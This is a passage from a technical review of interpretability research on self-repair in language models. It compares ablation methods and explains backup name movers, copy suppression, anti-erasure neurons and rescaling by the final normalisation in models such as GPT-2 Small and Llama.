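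Patrawala and colleagues then tested whether a layer reacts to its predecessor or whether both respond to the same text. They multiplied the predecessor's output by factors between 0 and 2. The next layer's opposition to that output increased nearly linearly with the factor. At a factor of 0, which is zero ablation, the similarity turned positive in some layers, meaning the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing output. They connect this to self-repair but warn that such extreme settings put the model in states it doesn't normally enter.

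In Llama 3.1 8B, they also approximated each layer's response to a small change in its input by a matrix, and examined its effect on the 50 strongest directions in the earlier layer's output. For pairs of layers that oppose each other, many of these directions had a response close to −1, meaning that the later layer subtracts about one unit for each unit the earlier layer adds, as in the erasure equation, $f = -x$. Other directions clustered around +0.5, which means the later layer reinforces them. The 50 directions cover only a little over 15 percent of the variance in the earlier layer's output, so full reversal is established for only a small part of it.

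These results are hard to read as a replication for two reasons. The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of each model, whereas McGrath and colleagues found erasure in late MLP blocks. And cosine similarity compares whole vectors, most of whose content may have nothing to do with the logit of the right answer. GPT-2 also shows no opposition between neighbouring layers, although researchers first found backup heads in that model. Both studies do find that removing a layer's output can relieve a suppression that was already operating.

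### Choosing the replacement value

McGrath and colleagues preferred resampling over replacing a layer's output with zeros, because they expected zeros to be unlike anything that occurs in training, unless the network was trained with whole layers dropped. The ablated layer's contribution fell to roughly zero when averaged over the 15 replacement prompts, as it should, but varied a great deal from one replacement to another. If the 15 draws are independent, averaging reduces the random error by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15.

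Mean ablation avoids this noise and takes less compute, but it can give a different result. It runs the model once with the layer's output replaced by its average, whereas resampling runs the model once for each replacement and averages the resulting logits. Suppose a layer writes +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later neuron responds with 1 to either value and with 0 to a value of 0. The neuron's response is 1 under every resample but 0 under mean ablation, because the layer's mean output is 0, a value the layer never produces.

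With $\sigma$ fixed, the direct effect depends linearly on the replacement, so mean and resample ablation give the same direct effect if they draw on the same prompts. Any difference between them must arise in the downstream layers, so the choice of method affects only the estimate of compensation.

Zero ablation causes a different problem, through the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The final residual stream became smaller in 91 percent of cases with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. A smaller stream has a smaller $\sigma$, which magnifies the remaining contributions. With another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No attention layer or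 MLP block came after the head, so none could have responded to the ablation. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three methods changed the normalisation by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda advise either freezing the normalisation during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* offers a way to compare methods. It separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by what the replacement puts in its place, for instance if it makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or if it contradicts the information from other components. To keep spoofing low, the method replaces the component's output with the constant

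$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big)\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $X$, $M_a(X)$ is the prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do better on average. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any loss above this minimum is therefore due to spoofing.

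The next table shows these results alongside those of a test by Gong and colleagues, also on GPT-2 Small and the IOI task. The first column of numbers gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each standard method, for the median component. The second gives each method's rank correlation with a careful ablation that replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The third shows how well ranking heads by single ablations identifies known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

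| Replacement | Optimal loss as share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with changed names | Detection of backup heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.603 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.691 |

Zero ablation does worst on all three. For the median component, spoofing accounts for about nine tenths of the loss measured with zero ablation and about two thirds of the loss measured with mean ablation, which many researchers use by default. All three methods are poor at finding backup heads, as expected when components are ablated one at a time. In the same test, a method that ablates the primary heads first scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement Gong and colleagues used, so the order of ablation mattered more than the replacement value.

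Optimal ablation has a drawback for work on self-repair. Later layers can still respond during the search for $a^*$, so the search will favour constants for which those layers compensate most. The resulting loss indicates how well the model could do without the component, which is worth knowing but differs from how much the component contributes in the intact run. Someone repeating the experiment with $a^*$ in step 3 might find more compensation than McGrath and colleagues did, partly because the replacement had been selected for it.

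The choice of replacement values sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that has learned from examples to add one to every sum. Removing a small set of attention heads made it return to ordinary addition in 100 percent of cases, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, means or values matched to each prompt. The experiment measured whether the answer was right, and the effect was as large as it could be. Compensation experiments measure fractions of a logit, so the choice can more easily change their results.

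*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation for practical reasons, though it acknowledges the objection that means can push a model into unnatural states and affect performance unpredictably. In early tests, proposed circuits had much more difficulty passing a stricter test that resamples from real text. Mean ablation also gives more complete circuits than patching in single activations. For a study of compensation, it seems best to report results from at least two ablation methods and to treat a response that appears under only one as doubtful.

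### Activations the model never normally meets

Resampling replaces a layer's output with a natural one, but that output may not fit naturally with the outputs of earlier layers. After the ablation, for example, the residual stream might hold one layer's output from a sentence about a city's location and all the earlier layers' outputs from a sentence about baseball.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining individual coordinates from natural states can produce a state outside the natural set. For example, if a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural states. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, well outside the disc.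 The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

Such a departure can be harmless if later layers ignore its direction. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. They stress that the same departure may be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. Self-repair is an example, because a backup is a pathway that lies idle in the intact run. Its activity after an ablation is misleading evidence of how the intact model answers, but it directly supports the claim that the model can still answer without layer 18. A response that occurs only because the residual stream is in an impossible state is more worrying, because neither claim covers it. Rushing and Nanda think many reported instances of self-repair could turn out to be of this kind.

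*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody has a ground truth for sorting these cases in a real network, but a control experiment can at least narrow the possibilities. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports one from an image model. Besides running ordinary ablations, the experimenters disturbed each block by the same amount at the same place, but in a way unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the content of the removed output, and the size of the disturbance didn't account for it. McGrath and colleagues ran no such comparison, which would help show whether layer 20 responds to the missing answer or to any disturbance as large as the loss of layer 18.

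### One model, one task, whole layers

The numbers above come from one 7-billion-parameter model, tested on short factual prompts that it could already answer. McGrath and colleagues list as open questions how often the effect occurs across the model's full training data, whether the length of the text matters, and whether the same layers compensate on different prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether 70 percent is typical of language models or particular to recalling facts in this one.

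They also measured only support for one token. An attention layer may produce information that later layers use for other purposes, and a later layer might restore the answer's logit without restoring that information. Ablating layer 18 hardly changed other attention layers, which could mean that those layers never used its output, or that layer 20 had replaced the missing information too. Telling these apart would require ablating several layers together.

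Averaging self-repair across prompts is also difficult. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair expressed as a fraction of the direct effect produces extreme values when the direct effect is close to zero. If a layer contributes 0.01 logits and the downstream layers happen to shift by 0.1, the fraction is 1,000 percent. Fitting a line across prompts, as McGrath and colleagues did, avoids the division but reduces 1,209 prompts to one slope per layer. A slope of 0.7 could mean 70 percent compensation on every prompt, or full compensation on most prompts and none on the rest.

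McGrath and colleagues expected whole layers to be too coarse a unit. A layer's total contribution can stay the same after an ablation even if one head's contribution rises and another's falls by the same amount. Similarly, layer 20's contribution could have grown because one head took over or because many heads each added a little.

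## Which downstream components compensate, and how

Ablating a whole layer shows that later layers respond, but not which heads or neurons inside them are responsible. Experiments on smaller components have found four mechanisms. Some attention heads begin to supply the missing answer. Other heads that had been suppressing that answer now suppress it less, and so do certain MLP neurons. The fourth mechanism is the final normalisation, which can magnify what is left in the residual stream even if no later component has changed its output. All four produce self-repair, but only the first could be a case of preemption.

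### Backup name movers

The first known example comes from the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of their circuit into seven classes, which form a rough pipeline. In the sentence about Mary and John, three classes detect that "John" occurs twice. Previous-token heads attend to the preceding token, duplicate-token heads attend from a repeated token to its earlier copy, and induction heads attend to the token that followed the earlier copy. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") move this information to the last position and steer the three name movers away from "John". The other two classes are eight backup name movers and two negative name movers. The negative name movers lower the score of "Mary".

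Anyone repeating the experiment should report how they decide whether an answer is correct. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for GPT-2 Small in its own run of the task, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3 percent by checking which of the two names scored higher.

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the gap between the two names barely narrowed. In Ahmad and colleagues' summary, a backup name mover engaged and the negative name movers had less effect. Gong and colleagues measured the gap and the heads' contributions before and after the same ablation, which replaced the name movers' outputs with zeros. The fourth row below shows the part of the gap that no attention head accounts for.

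| Contribution to the gap between "Mary" and "John" | Intact run | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0.00 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Gap (rounded, like the other rows) | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The eight backups account for only about half of the compensation, although Gong and colleagues attribute the small change in the gap to them. The combined effect of the other 133 heads changed slightly more, from opposing the right name to supporting it. These heads include the two negative name movers, so part of the change comes from heads that suppress "Mary" less.

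The backups contribute causally. With the name movers ablated, Gong and colleagues froze the backups' outputs at the values they had in the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. The gap narrowed by a further 0.57, only half of the 1.11 that the backups had added. The remaining heads probably responded to the freezing as well. Self-repair therefore also affects experiments designed to measure it, and this result likely understates the backups' contribution.

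Backup name movers read the same kind of input as name movers. In the intact run, they already attend from the last position to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. One of them, L10H6 (layer 10, head 6, both counted from zero), gives "Mary" a weight of 0.29 but contributes only 0.07 to the gap. After the ablation, its contribution triples to 0.21, which is still small, so no single head replaces the name movers.

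Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to move names. The information that triggers name moving is therefore available before the name movers run, and in the intact run something later reduces the backups' response to it. But this experiment also removes the influence of every other component between the two groups, so it doesn't show that the name movers are responsible.

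Better evidence for their role comes from the model's weights. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) combined the weights that determine what a name mover writes with those that determine where a later head attends, to calculate how copying a name changes the later head's attention to that name. For backup heads, this attention falls, so when a name mover copies "Mary", the backups copy "Mary" less. This is the closest known counterpart in a language model to assassin B holding his fire.

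Most backups respond mainly to something in the name movers' output other than the prediction of "Mary", which is the part of the output along that token's direction in the unembedding matrix. McDougall and colleagues split the change in the name movers' output into a part along the "Mary" direction and a part perpendicular to it. They then edited the parts separately into the inputs that determine where later heads attend. Leaving out the "Mary" part made little difference to most backups, so the signal that controls them must lie mainly in the perpendicular part, which researchers haven't yet interpreted. An experimenter who erased only the prediction of "Mary" might therefore never activate the backups.

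A head's position also limits what it can respond to. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, and McDougall and colleagues place name movers in layer 9. A backup in layer 9 doesn't receive the output of a name mover in the same layer, so it can't respond when that name mover is removed. Its measured contribution may still change slightly, because Gong and colleagues compute each run's contributions using that run's own normalisation.

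"Backup" describes what these heads do in this task, and they may do more elsewhere. Wang and colleagues treated them as a separate class, but Rushing and Nanda report that they also move names on more general text. Even on IOI sentences, these heads contribute 0.57 to the gap in the intact run. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backups they could test are counterweights. The next section examines that claim.

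### Copy suppression

The two negative name movers are L10H7 and L11H10. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 across ordinary web text and found that it mainly performs copy suppression. When earlier components predict that the next token will repeat one already in the text, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict a second "love", and L10H7 suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

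The head's weights match this description. The researchers calculated how L10H7 changes every logit when it attends to a given token, and for 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head attends when the residual stream at the current position predicts a given token, and for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the predicted token received the highest attention score. These calculations use simplified inputs, so the researchers also ran the head on real text and removed everything it did except these two behaviours. The two behaviours alone preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

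In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence. L10H7 and L11H10 act as counterweights even before any ablation. They respond to the prediction by attending to "Mary" and lowering its score, though not enough to change the model's answer. When an experimenter ablates the name movers, the prediction weakens, so the two heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less, which restores part of the lost score.

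To measure how much of the compensation this explains, McDougall and colleagues recorded each downstream head's contribution to the gap before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The share due to head $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all heads downstream of the name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39 percent. This is a share of the help that downstream heads supply. It doesn't mean that the two heads restore 39 percent of the name movers' direct effect. There is also some ambiguity about which heads the experiment removed, because the text describes an ablation of all three name movers and a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9.

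The 39 percent fits reasonably well with Gong and colleagues' later measurements. There, the heads outside the ablated set added 2.28 to the gap. If 39 percent of that came from L10H7 and L11H10, those two heads supplied about 0.89, the backups supplied 1.11, and all other heads together supplied less than 0.3. The two experiments may not have used the same ablation, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that release and takeover contribute similar amounts to the best-known case of self-repair.

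The two kinds of head respond to the same event in opposite ways:

| Type of head | When name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit | Attends less, suppresses less |
| Backup name mover | Attends to it less | Raises its logit | Attends more, copies more |

Both changes raise the score of "Mary", so the size of the change is not enough to tell them apart, but the sign of the head's contribution in the intact run is. The signal the heads respond to also distinguishes them, at least in part, because the "Mary" direction influences the negative heads but seems to have little influence on most backups. McDougall and colleagues caution that the negative heads' behaviour in this task depends on more than that direction.

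Copy suppressors can also compensate for one another. When L10H7 lowers a token's score, the prediction is weaker by the time it reaches L11H10, so L11H10 suppresses it less. If a researcher ablates L10H7, L11H10 suppresses the token more. A researcher who ablated only L10H7 would therefore underestimate how strongly the model suppresses copying, just as one who ablates a name mover underestimates how strongly that head supports the answer.

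The evidence is thinner for other models. When McDougall and colleagues tested every head in GPT-2 Medium for the attention pattern, two stood out, and both were among the model's three most negative heads on the indirect object task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, but had no detailed account of the mechanism in larger models. The 39 percent figure applies to a single task in GPT-2 Small.

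### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues found that MLP blocks suppress an answer less after an earlier layer is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this weaker suppression "anti-erasure" and looked for the neurons responsible. An anti-erasure neuron takes input that depends on the earlier component's output and suppresses the token that the component supports, so ablating the component weakens the suppression.

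Erasure requires a causal link between the two components. Suppose an early component activates both a head that promotes a token and a neuron that opposes it. Their contributions have opposite signs on every prompt, but the neuron isn't responding to the head and will stay active if the head is ablated. A negative correlation between two components in the intact run therefore doesn't establish erasure. Testing for it requires ablating one component and checking whether the other changes.

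Rushing and Nanda's clearest example is L10H11, a head just before the last MLP block in Pythia-160M. They ablated it by resampling and kept the 2 percent of tokens on which the last MLP block compensated most. For each of these tokens, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token had risen most. That contribution was usually negative in the intact run and less negative after the ablation.

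The MLP block as a whole, however, nearly always supported the correct token in the intact run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all but one of a block's neurons together contribute +2.0 and the remaining one contributes −0.5, for a total of +1.5. After the ablation, that one neuron's contribution shrinks to −0.1 and the total rises to +1.9. Measured as one component, the block appears to support the correct token more strongly, but the whole increase comes from one neuron opposing it less. The layer-by-layer procedure described earlier is therefore limited, because the sign of a layer's intact contribution can hide neurons with the opposite effect.

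Rushing and Nanda tested how widely compensation is spread across neurons by ablating one late head in each of four models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B). They looked at the 2 percent of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect and ranked the neurons of the final MLP block by how much each one compensated. In Llama-7B, the top neuron, one of 11,008 in the block, restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect on more than 40 percent of these tokens. They also report anecdotally that a few top neurons often accounted for most of the block's net compensation.

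They give no overall share for anti-erasure because they found that small changes in the set-up could alter any summary figure. One reason is that many changes cancel out. About 60 percent of the neurons in the final block hardly changed, but the other 40 percent shifted by small amounts in both directions. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that compensated most accounted for only about half of all the movement in the block, counting both rises and falls. So although the net effect is concentrated in a few neurons, the full response is spread across many. The top-ranked neurons are also not always erasers. In Llama-7B, only the top one typically opposed the correct token in the intact run.

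The neurons that compensate also change from prompt to prompt. For each of the 2 percent of tokens with the strongest response to L10H11's ablation, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most. No neuron appeared in more than 16 percent of the lists. A set of compensating neurons found on one prompt may therefore be of little use on another. Attention heads such as L10H7 are easier to study because their role is stable across a wide range of text.

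Picking the neuron whose contribution to the correct token rose most also creates a selection problem. A strongly active neuron has more room to lose activation than to gain it, so almost any disturbance may weaken it. If it was opposing the correct token, weakening it looks like compensation. Searching thousands of neurons for the largest rise would then tend to find neurons of this kind, even if none was responding specifically to the missing head. A control like the one used for MambaVision, with an equally large but unrelated disturbance, would show how much of the pattern this explains.

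### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The last mechanism needs no head or neuron to respond, because a smaller residual stream has a smaller $\sigma$, which magnifies whatever contributions remain.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, with 1 contributed by the ablated head and 9 by all other components. The residual stream's norm is 10 in the intact run and falls to 9 after the ablation. Normalization then divides by 9 instead of 10, which multiplies the remaining contributions by 10/9 and raises their total from 9 logits to 10. The head's direct effect is 1 and its total effect is 0. An experimenter would see complete self-repair, even though the other components' outputs did not change.

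To put this in general terms, let $L$ be the intact logit, $D$ the head's direct effect, and $g = \sigma/\sigma'$ the ratio of the normalisation factor before the ablation to the factor after it. If no later component responds, the new logit is $g(L - D)$, and

$$\text{total effect} = L - g(L - D) = D - (g - 1)(L - D).$$

The last term is the amount restored, which depends on how far the stream shrinks and how much of the logit came from other components. Rushing and Nanda, who derived an equivalent formula, point out that even a ratio of 1.02 matters. It restores 0.2 logits when 10 remain, and a direct effect above 1 is already considered large in many models.

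A stream doesn't have to shrink when a component is removed. With zero ablation, removing an output $c$ from the stream $r$ changes the squared norm by

$$\lVert r - c \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2 = -2\, r \cdot c + \lVert c \rVert^2.$$

Removing $c$ shrinks the stream if $c$ points closely enough in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda expect this to be common, particularly on tokens where a head strongly supports the right answer, because other components are probably supporting that answer too. A resampled replacement is unlikely to point in the same direction, so it won't restore the lost length.

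Rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, apart from any constant bias. It can restore a token's score or probability but can't change which token ranks first. If an ablation moves the right answer out of first place and the answer then returns to first, some component must have responded.

#### Three estimates

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much normalisation contributes to self-repair in several models. They resampled each head's output on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They then subtracted the changes in later heads and MLP blocks from the total self-repair and attributed the rest to normalisation. This remainder averaged around 30 percent of the head's direct effect across many layers.

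The paper presents the 30 percent average as a sign that normalisation matters and warns against treating it as a precise measurement. To stop extreme values from dominating the average, the paper caps each token's fraction between 0 and 100 percent, but this can distort the result. If normalisation restored 50 percent of the direct effect on one token and made the loss 50 percent worse on another, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 25 percent. The paper also notes that the figure could mean that normalisation restores more than the entire direct effect in about 30 percent of cases. Elsewhere, it describes the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0, self-repair totals 0.6 and normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation accounts for 30 percent of the direct effect but 50 percent of the self-repair.

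Two studies from 2026 examined rescaling in different settings. Ahmad and colleagues had models judge whether statements were true or false. They replaced the activation of one or two key neurons with its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind, sometimes pushing it well beyond that value, and measured how much a later neuron's support for the verdict increased. In one neuron from each of three models, rescaling could explain at most 4.5 percent of this increase, and at most 0.6 percent when the replacement stayed within the natural range. In half the cases, rescaling would have pushed the neuron's contribution the wrong way. Several neurons also switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which rescaling can't cause because it multiplies the contribution by a positive number.

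Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation in GPT-2 Small by recording $\sigma$ at every normalisation step in the intact run and reusing those values after ablating the name movers. They then tried to identify the eight known backups by looking for heads whose removal now mattered more. Freezing raised the detection score, on the scale used earlier, from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 81 percent of their growth in importance, while the average for other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Normalisation had therefore been adding background growth that made the backups harder to distinguish, but it hadn't created the backup signal.

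#### Why the estimates differ

Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent is the share of a head's lost effect on the logit that comes back because the model magnifies everything that remains. Ahmad and colleagues' 4.5 percent is the share of the change in a single neuron's contribution that is due to magnification. The second share can be tiny while the first is large. In Gemma 2, for instance, the swap magnified everything by 8 percent on false statements. The audited neuron's intact contribution was −0.72, so magnification would have changed it by about −0.06, but it actually changed by +1.33. The same 8 percent accounts for about 0.2 of the model's remaining margin of 2.80 in favour of the right verdict.

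The interventions also differ. Deleting a vector that points in the same direction as the stream tends to shrink the stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced the vector with one carrying the opposite kind of signal. A small swap may reduce the stream's norm, but a strong enough swap increases it, because the squared length of the change grows faster than the reduction. In two of their three models, the stream grew on true statements as they strengthened the swap, which reduced the remaining contributions. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation is a source of self-repair under deletion and recommend freezing it in deletion experiments.

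How much normalisation can restore also depends on which output is measured. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of the correct token, which many components usually support, so much of it remains to be magnified after one head is removed. In the indirect object task, the usual measure is the difference between two names' logits. The name movers supply 2.52 of its 2.57 logits, so removing them leaves about 0.05. Even if the residual stream shrank enough for normalisation to magnify everything by 10 percent, the remainder would grow by less than 0.01. Normalisation alone therefore can't explain the self-repair in this task, though it can magnify what the backups add. Gong and colleagues' detection method measures changes across the whole output distribution, where much more is left to rescale. This may be why freezing the normalisation still improved their results.

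### Identifying the mechanism in an experiment

Several mechanisms can operate after the same ablation, and their published shares can't be added together. The 39 percent for copy suppression is a share of the help from downstream heads in one task, while the 30 percent for normalisation is a share of a head's direct effect on selected tokens of general text. To find out what is compensating in a new case, an experimenter has to measure each mechanism separately. It makes sense to start with normalisation, because holding $\sigma$ at its intact value removes normalisation's influence from the other measurements.

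| Mechanism | Activity in the intact run | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup head takes over | Small positive contribution to the answer; may do the same job on other text | Contribution rises clearly after the ablation with $\sigma$ fixed, and holding the head at its intact output makes the answer worse |
| Copy suppression | Attends to a token that the model already predicts and lowers its logit | Attention to that token falls after the ablation, and the head's negative contribution shrinks |
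| Anti-erasure neuron | Negative contribution, sometimes inside an MLP block whose total is positive | Contribution of each neuron before and after the ablation, compared with an unrelated disturbance of the same size |
| Final normalisation | Divides every contribution by $\sigma$ | Hold all later outputs at their intact values, then compare the logit with $\sigma$ fixed and with $\sigma$ recomputed |

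## Was the compensating component silent before the removal?

A preempted component contributes little in the intact run and more once the primary component's signal is gone. Gong and colleagues call the backup name movers "dormant" heads that an ablation activates, which would make them preempted. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the primary component, and that an ablation only removes this opposition. If they are right, most of what researchers have called backup behaviour comes from opposing components, and preemption is the wrong concept for it.

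### Why one deletion can't settle it

Suppose an experimenter deletes a primary component and finds that a downstream component's contribution to the right answer rises by 1.0 logits. At least three kinds of component could produce this result. The table gives their contributions, in invented numbers, as the experimenter weakens, removes and then reverses the primary component's signal.

| Primary component's signal | Counterweight | Gradual backup | Switching backup |
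|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Half left | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half reversed | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fully reversed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

All three contributions rise by 1.0 between the intact run and the removal. Measurements from the intact run identify the counterweight, because only its contribution starts below zero, but they don't distinguish the gradual backup from the switching one. To tell those two apart, the experimenter needs an intermediate setting, such as half the signal.

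### A scale for ablations

Ahmad and colleagues designed a method that covers all five rows. They used the true-or-false task described earlier to test versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, the primary components here, carried 53 to 57 percent of the model's total effect on the verdict. Each true statement in the task is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts.

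Let $a(x)$ be a primary neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint $m$ represents what the two statements have in common, and their difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ represents what distinguishes true from false. The experimenter chooses a dose $\lambda$ and sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation intact. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the intact activation and the partner statement's activation, which removes the true-or-false signal. A dose of −1 sets it to the partner's activation, which reverses the signal, and doses below −1 push it past that value.

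Any ordinary ablation that sets the neuron to a value $v$ also has a dose, which follows from solving the same equation for $\lambda$:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation then has a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal, and +1.5 on the false statement, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove.

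Mean ablation has an average dose of 0 if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. But the formula divides by $\Delta$, so the dose can be very large for a pair on which the neuron hardly distinguishes true from false. The largest dose in these experiments had a magnitude of 5.1. With resampling, a replacement from a statement of the same kind has a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, while one from the opposite kind has a dose near −1. The experimenter doesn't control the dose with any of the three methods. For one name mover in GPT-2 Small, mean ablation put the dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs.

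### Reading the downstream component

A second intervention measures the contribution of the downstream component $r$. With the primary neurons at dose $\lambda$, the experimenter replaces $r$'s activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the same dose. The contribution $E_r(\lambda)$ is the amount by which this replacement lowers the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. It is positive if $r$ supports the right verdict and negative if $r$ opposes it.

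At dose 0, the primary neurons have the same activation on both statements. If $r$ still contributes there, the information it uses must have reached it by another route, which a backup needs.

Between doses of −1 and +1, Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at dose 0 and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. Each component gets one slope but separate values of $\text{own}_r$ for true and false statements. In the intact run $\lambda$ is 1, so the contribution is $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$.

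One neuron in the last layer of Mistral promotes the word "false". On true statements, its fitted line has $\text{own}_r = -0.404$ and $\gamma_r = -0.399$. The measured column below is for the same neuron.

| Dose | Calculation | Contribution on the line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.404 − 0.399 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.404 | −0.40 | |
| −1 (fully reversed) | −0.404 + 0.399 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
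| −3 | −0.404 + 1.197 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −7 | −0.404 + 2.793 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

Removing the signal raises this neuron's contribution by 0.40 logits, which would count as self-repair in an ablation study. But the neuron still opposes the right verdict at dose 0. It clearly supports the verdict only at doses beyond −1, where the primary neurons push strongly towards the wrong answer, so opposing them helps the right one.

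The same reasoning applies to a more impressive case in Gemma, where, at a dose of −1, a single neuron restored 17 percent of the lost margin on true statements and 25 percent on false ones. Its fitted contribution at dose 0 is negative for both, so at dose −1 it supports the right verdict only because the primary signal points the wrong way. Ahmad and colleagues show that, if the linear law holds, an ablation that puts the same value into both statements can only remove the part of a component's contribution that depends on the primary signal, so it can't produce this kind of reversal.

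### What the downstream components did

The experiment covered 81 downstream "directions", most of them single MLP neurons and the rest parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. After a correction for testing many at once, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays, which pass the primary signal on.

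They fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½ and compared the results with the predictions. For half of the directions, the prediction was off by no more than 9 percent of the direction's full range of response. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the new measurements (out-of-sample $R^2$), depending on the model.

This is good evidence against a switch that opens at the same dose on every prompt. The switching backup from the first table, for example, contributes 0 in the intact run and 1 at doses 0 and −1. The best straight line through these three points predicts 0.42 at dose +½, where the true value is 0, an error of 42 percent of the backup's range.

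The fits are weaker evidence against the component switching abruptly at different doses on different prompts, because they describe averages over several hundred statement pairs. If each pair had its own threshold, and the thresholds were spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average response would be a straight line even though the component switched abruptly on every prompt.

The response isn't exactly linear even on average. A curve through the same three points predicted the half doses with about one sixth of the line's misfit, although allowing for curvature hardly changed the slopes. Beyond −1, most responses level off, as in the Mistral example, and only ten of the 68 directions stay close to their lines. The law is an approximation for activations within the natural range.

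The ratio of 52 to 16 is also weak evidence of how common counterweights are. The experimenters chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "fake". In Qwen alone, their scan marked 6,310 such directions, but they tested only 16 downstream of the model's primary neurons. They would have missed any component whose effect on the vocabulary wasn't readable, and they acknowledge that the ratio is specific to their selection.

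### A negative slope doesn't establish opposition

A bigger problem is that the definition used by Ahmad and colleagues would label both the counterweight and the gradual backup in the first table as counterweights. Both have a slope of −1, and they differ only in $\text{own}_r$, which is 0 for the counterweight and 1 for the backup. To find out whether a component was opposing the right answer in the intact run, one has to add the slope to $\text{own}_r$.

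Their published fits allow this for the 34 negative-slope directions in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The sum is negative for 27 of them, positive for six and almost exactly zero for one. The six directions with the steepest slopes all oppose the verdict. So the claim of prior opposition holds for most of these components, including those that respond most strongly, but not for all.

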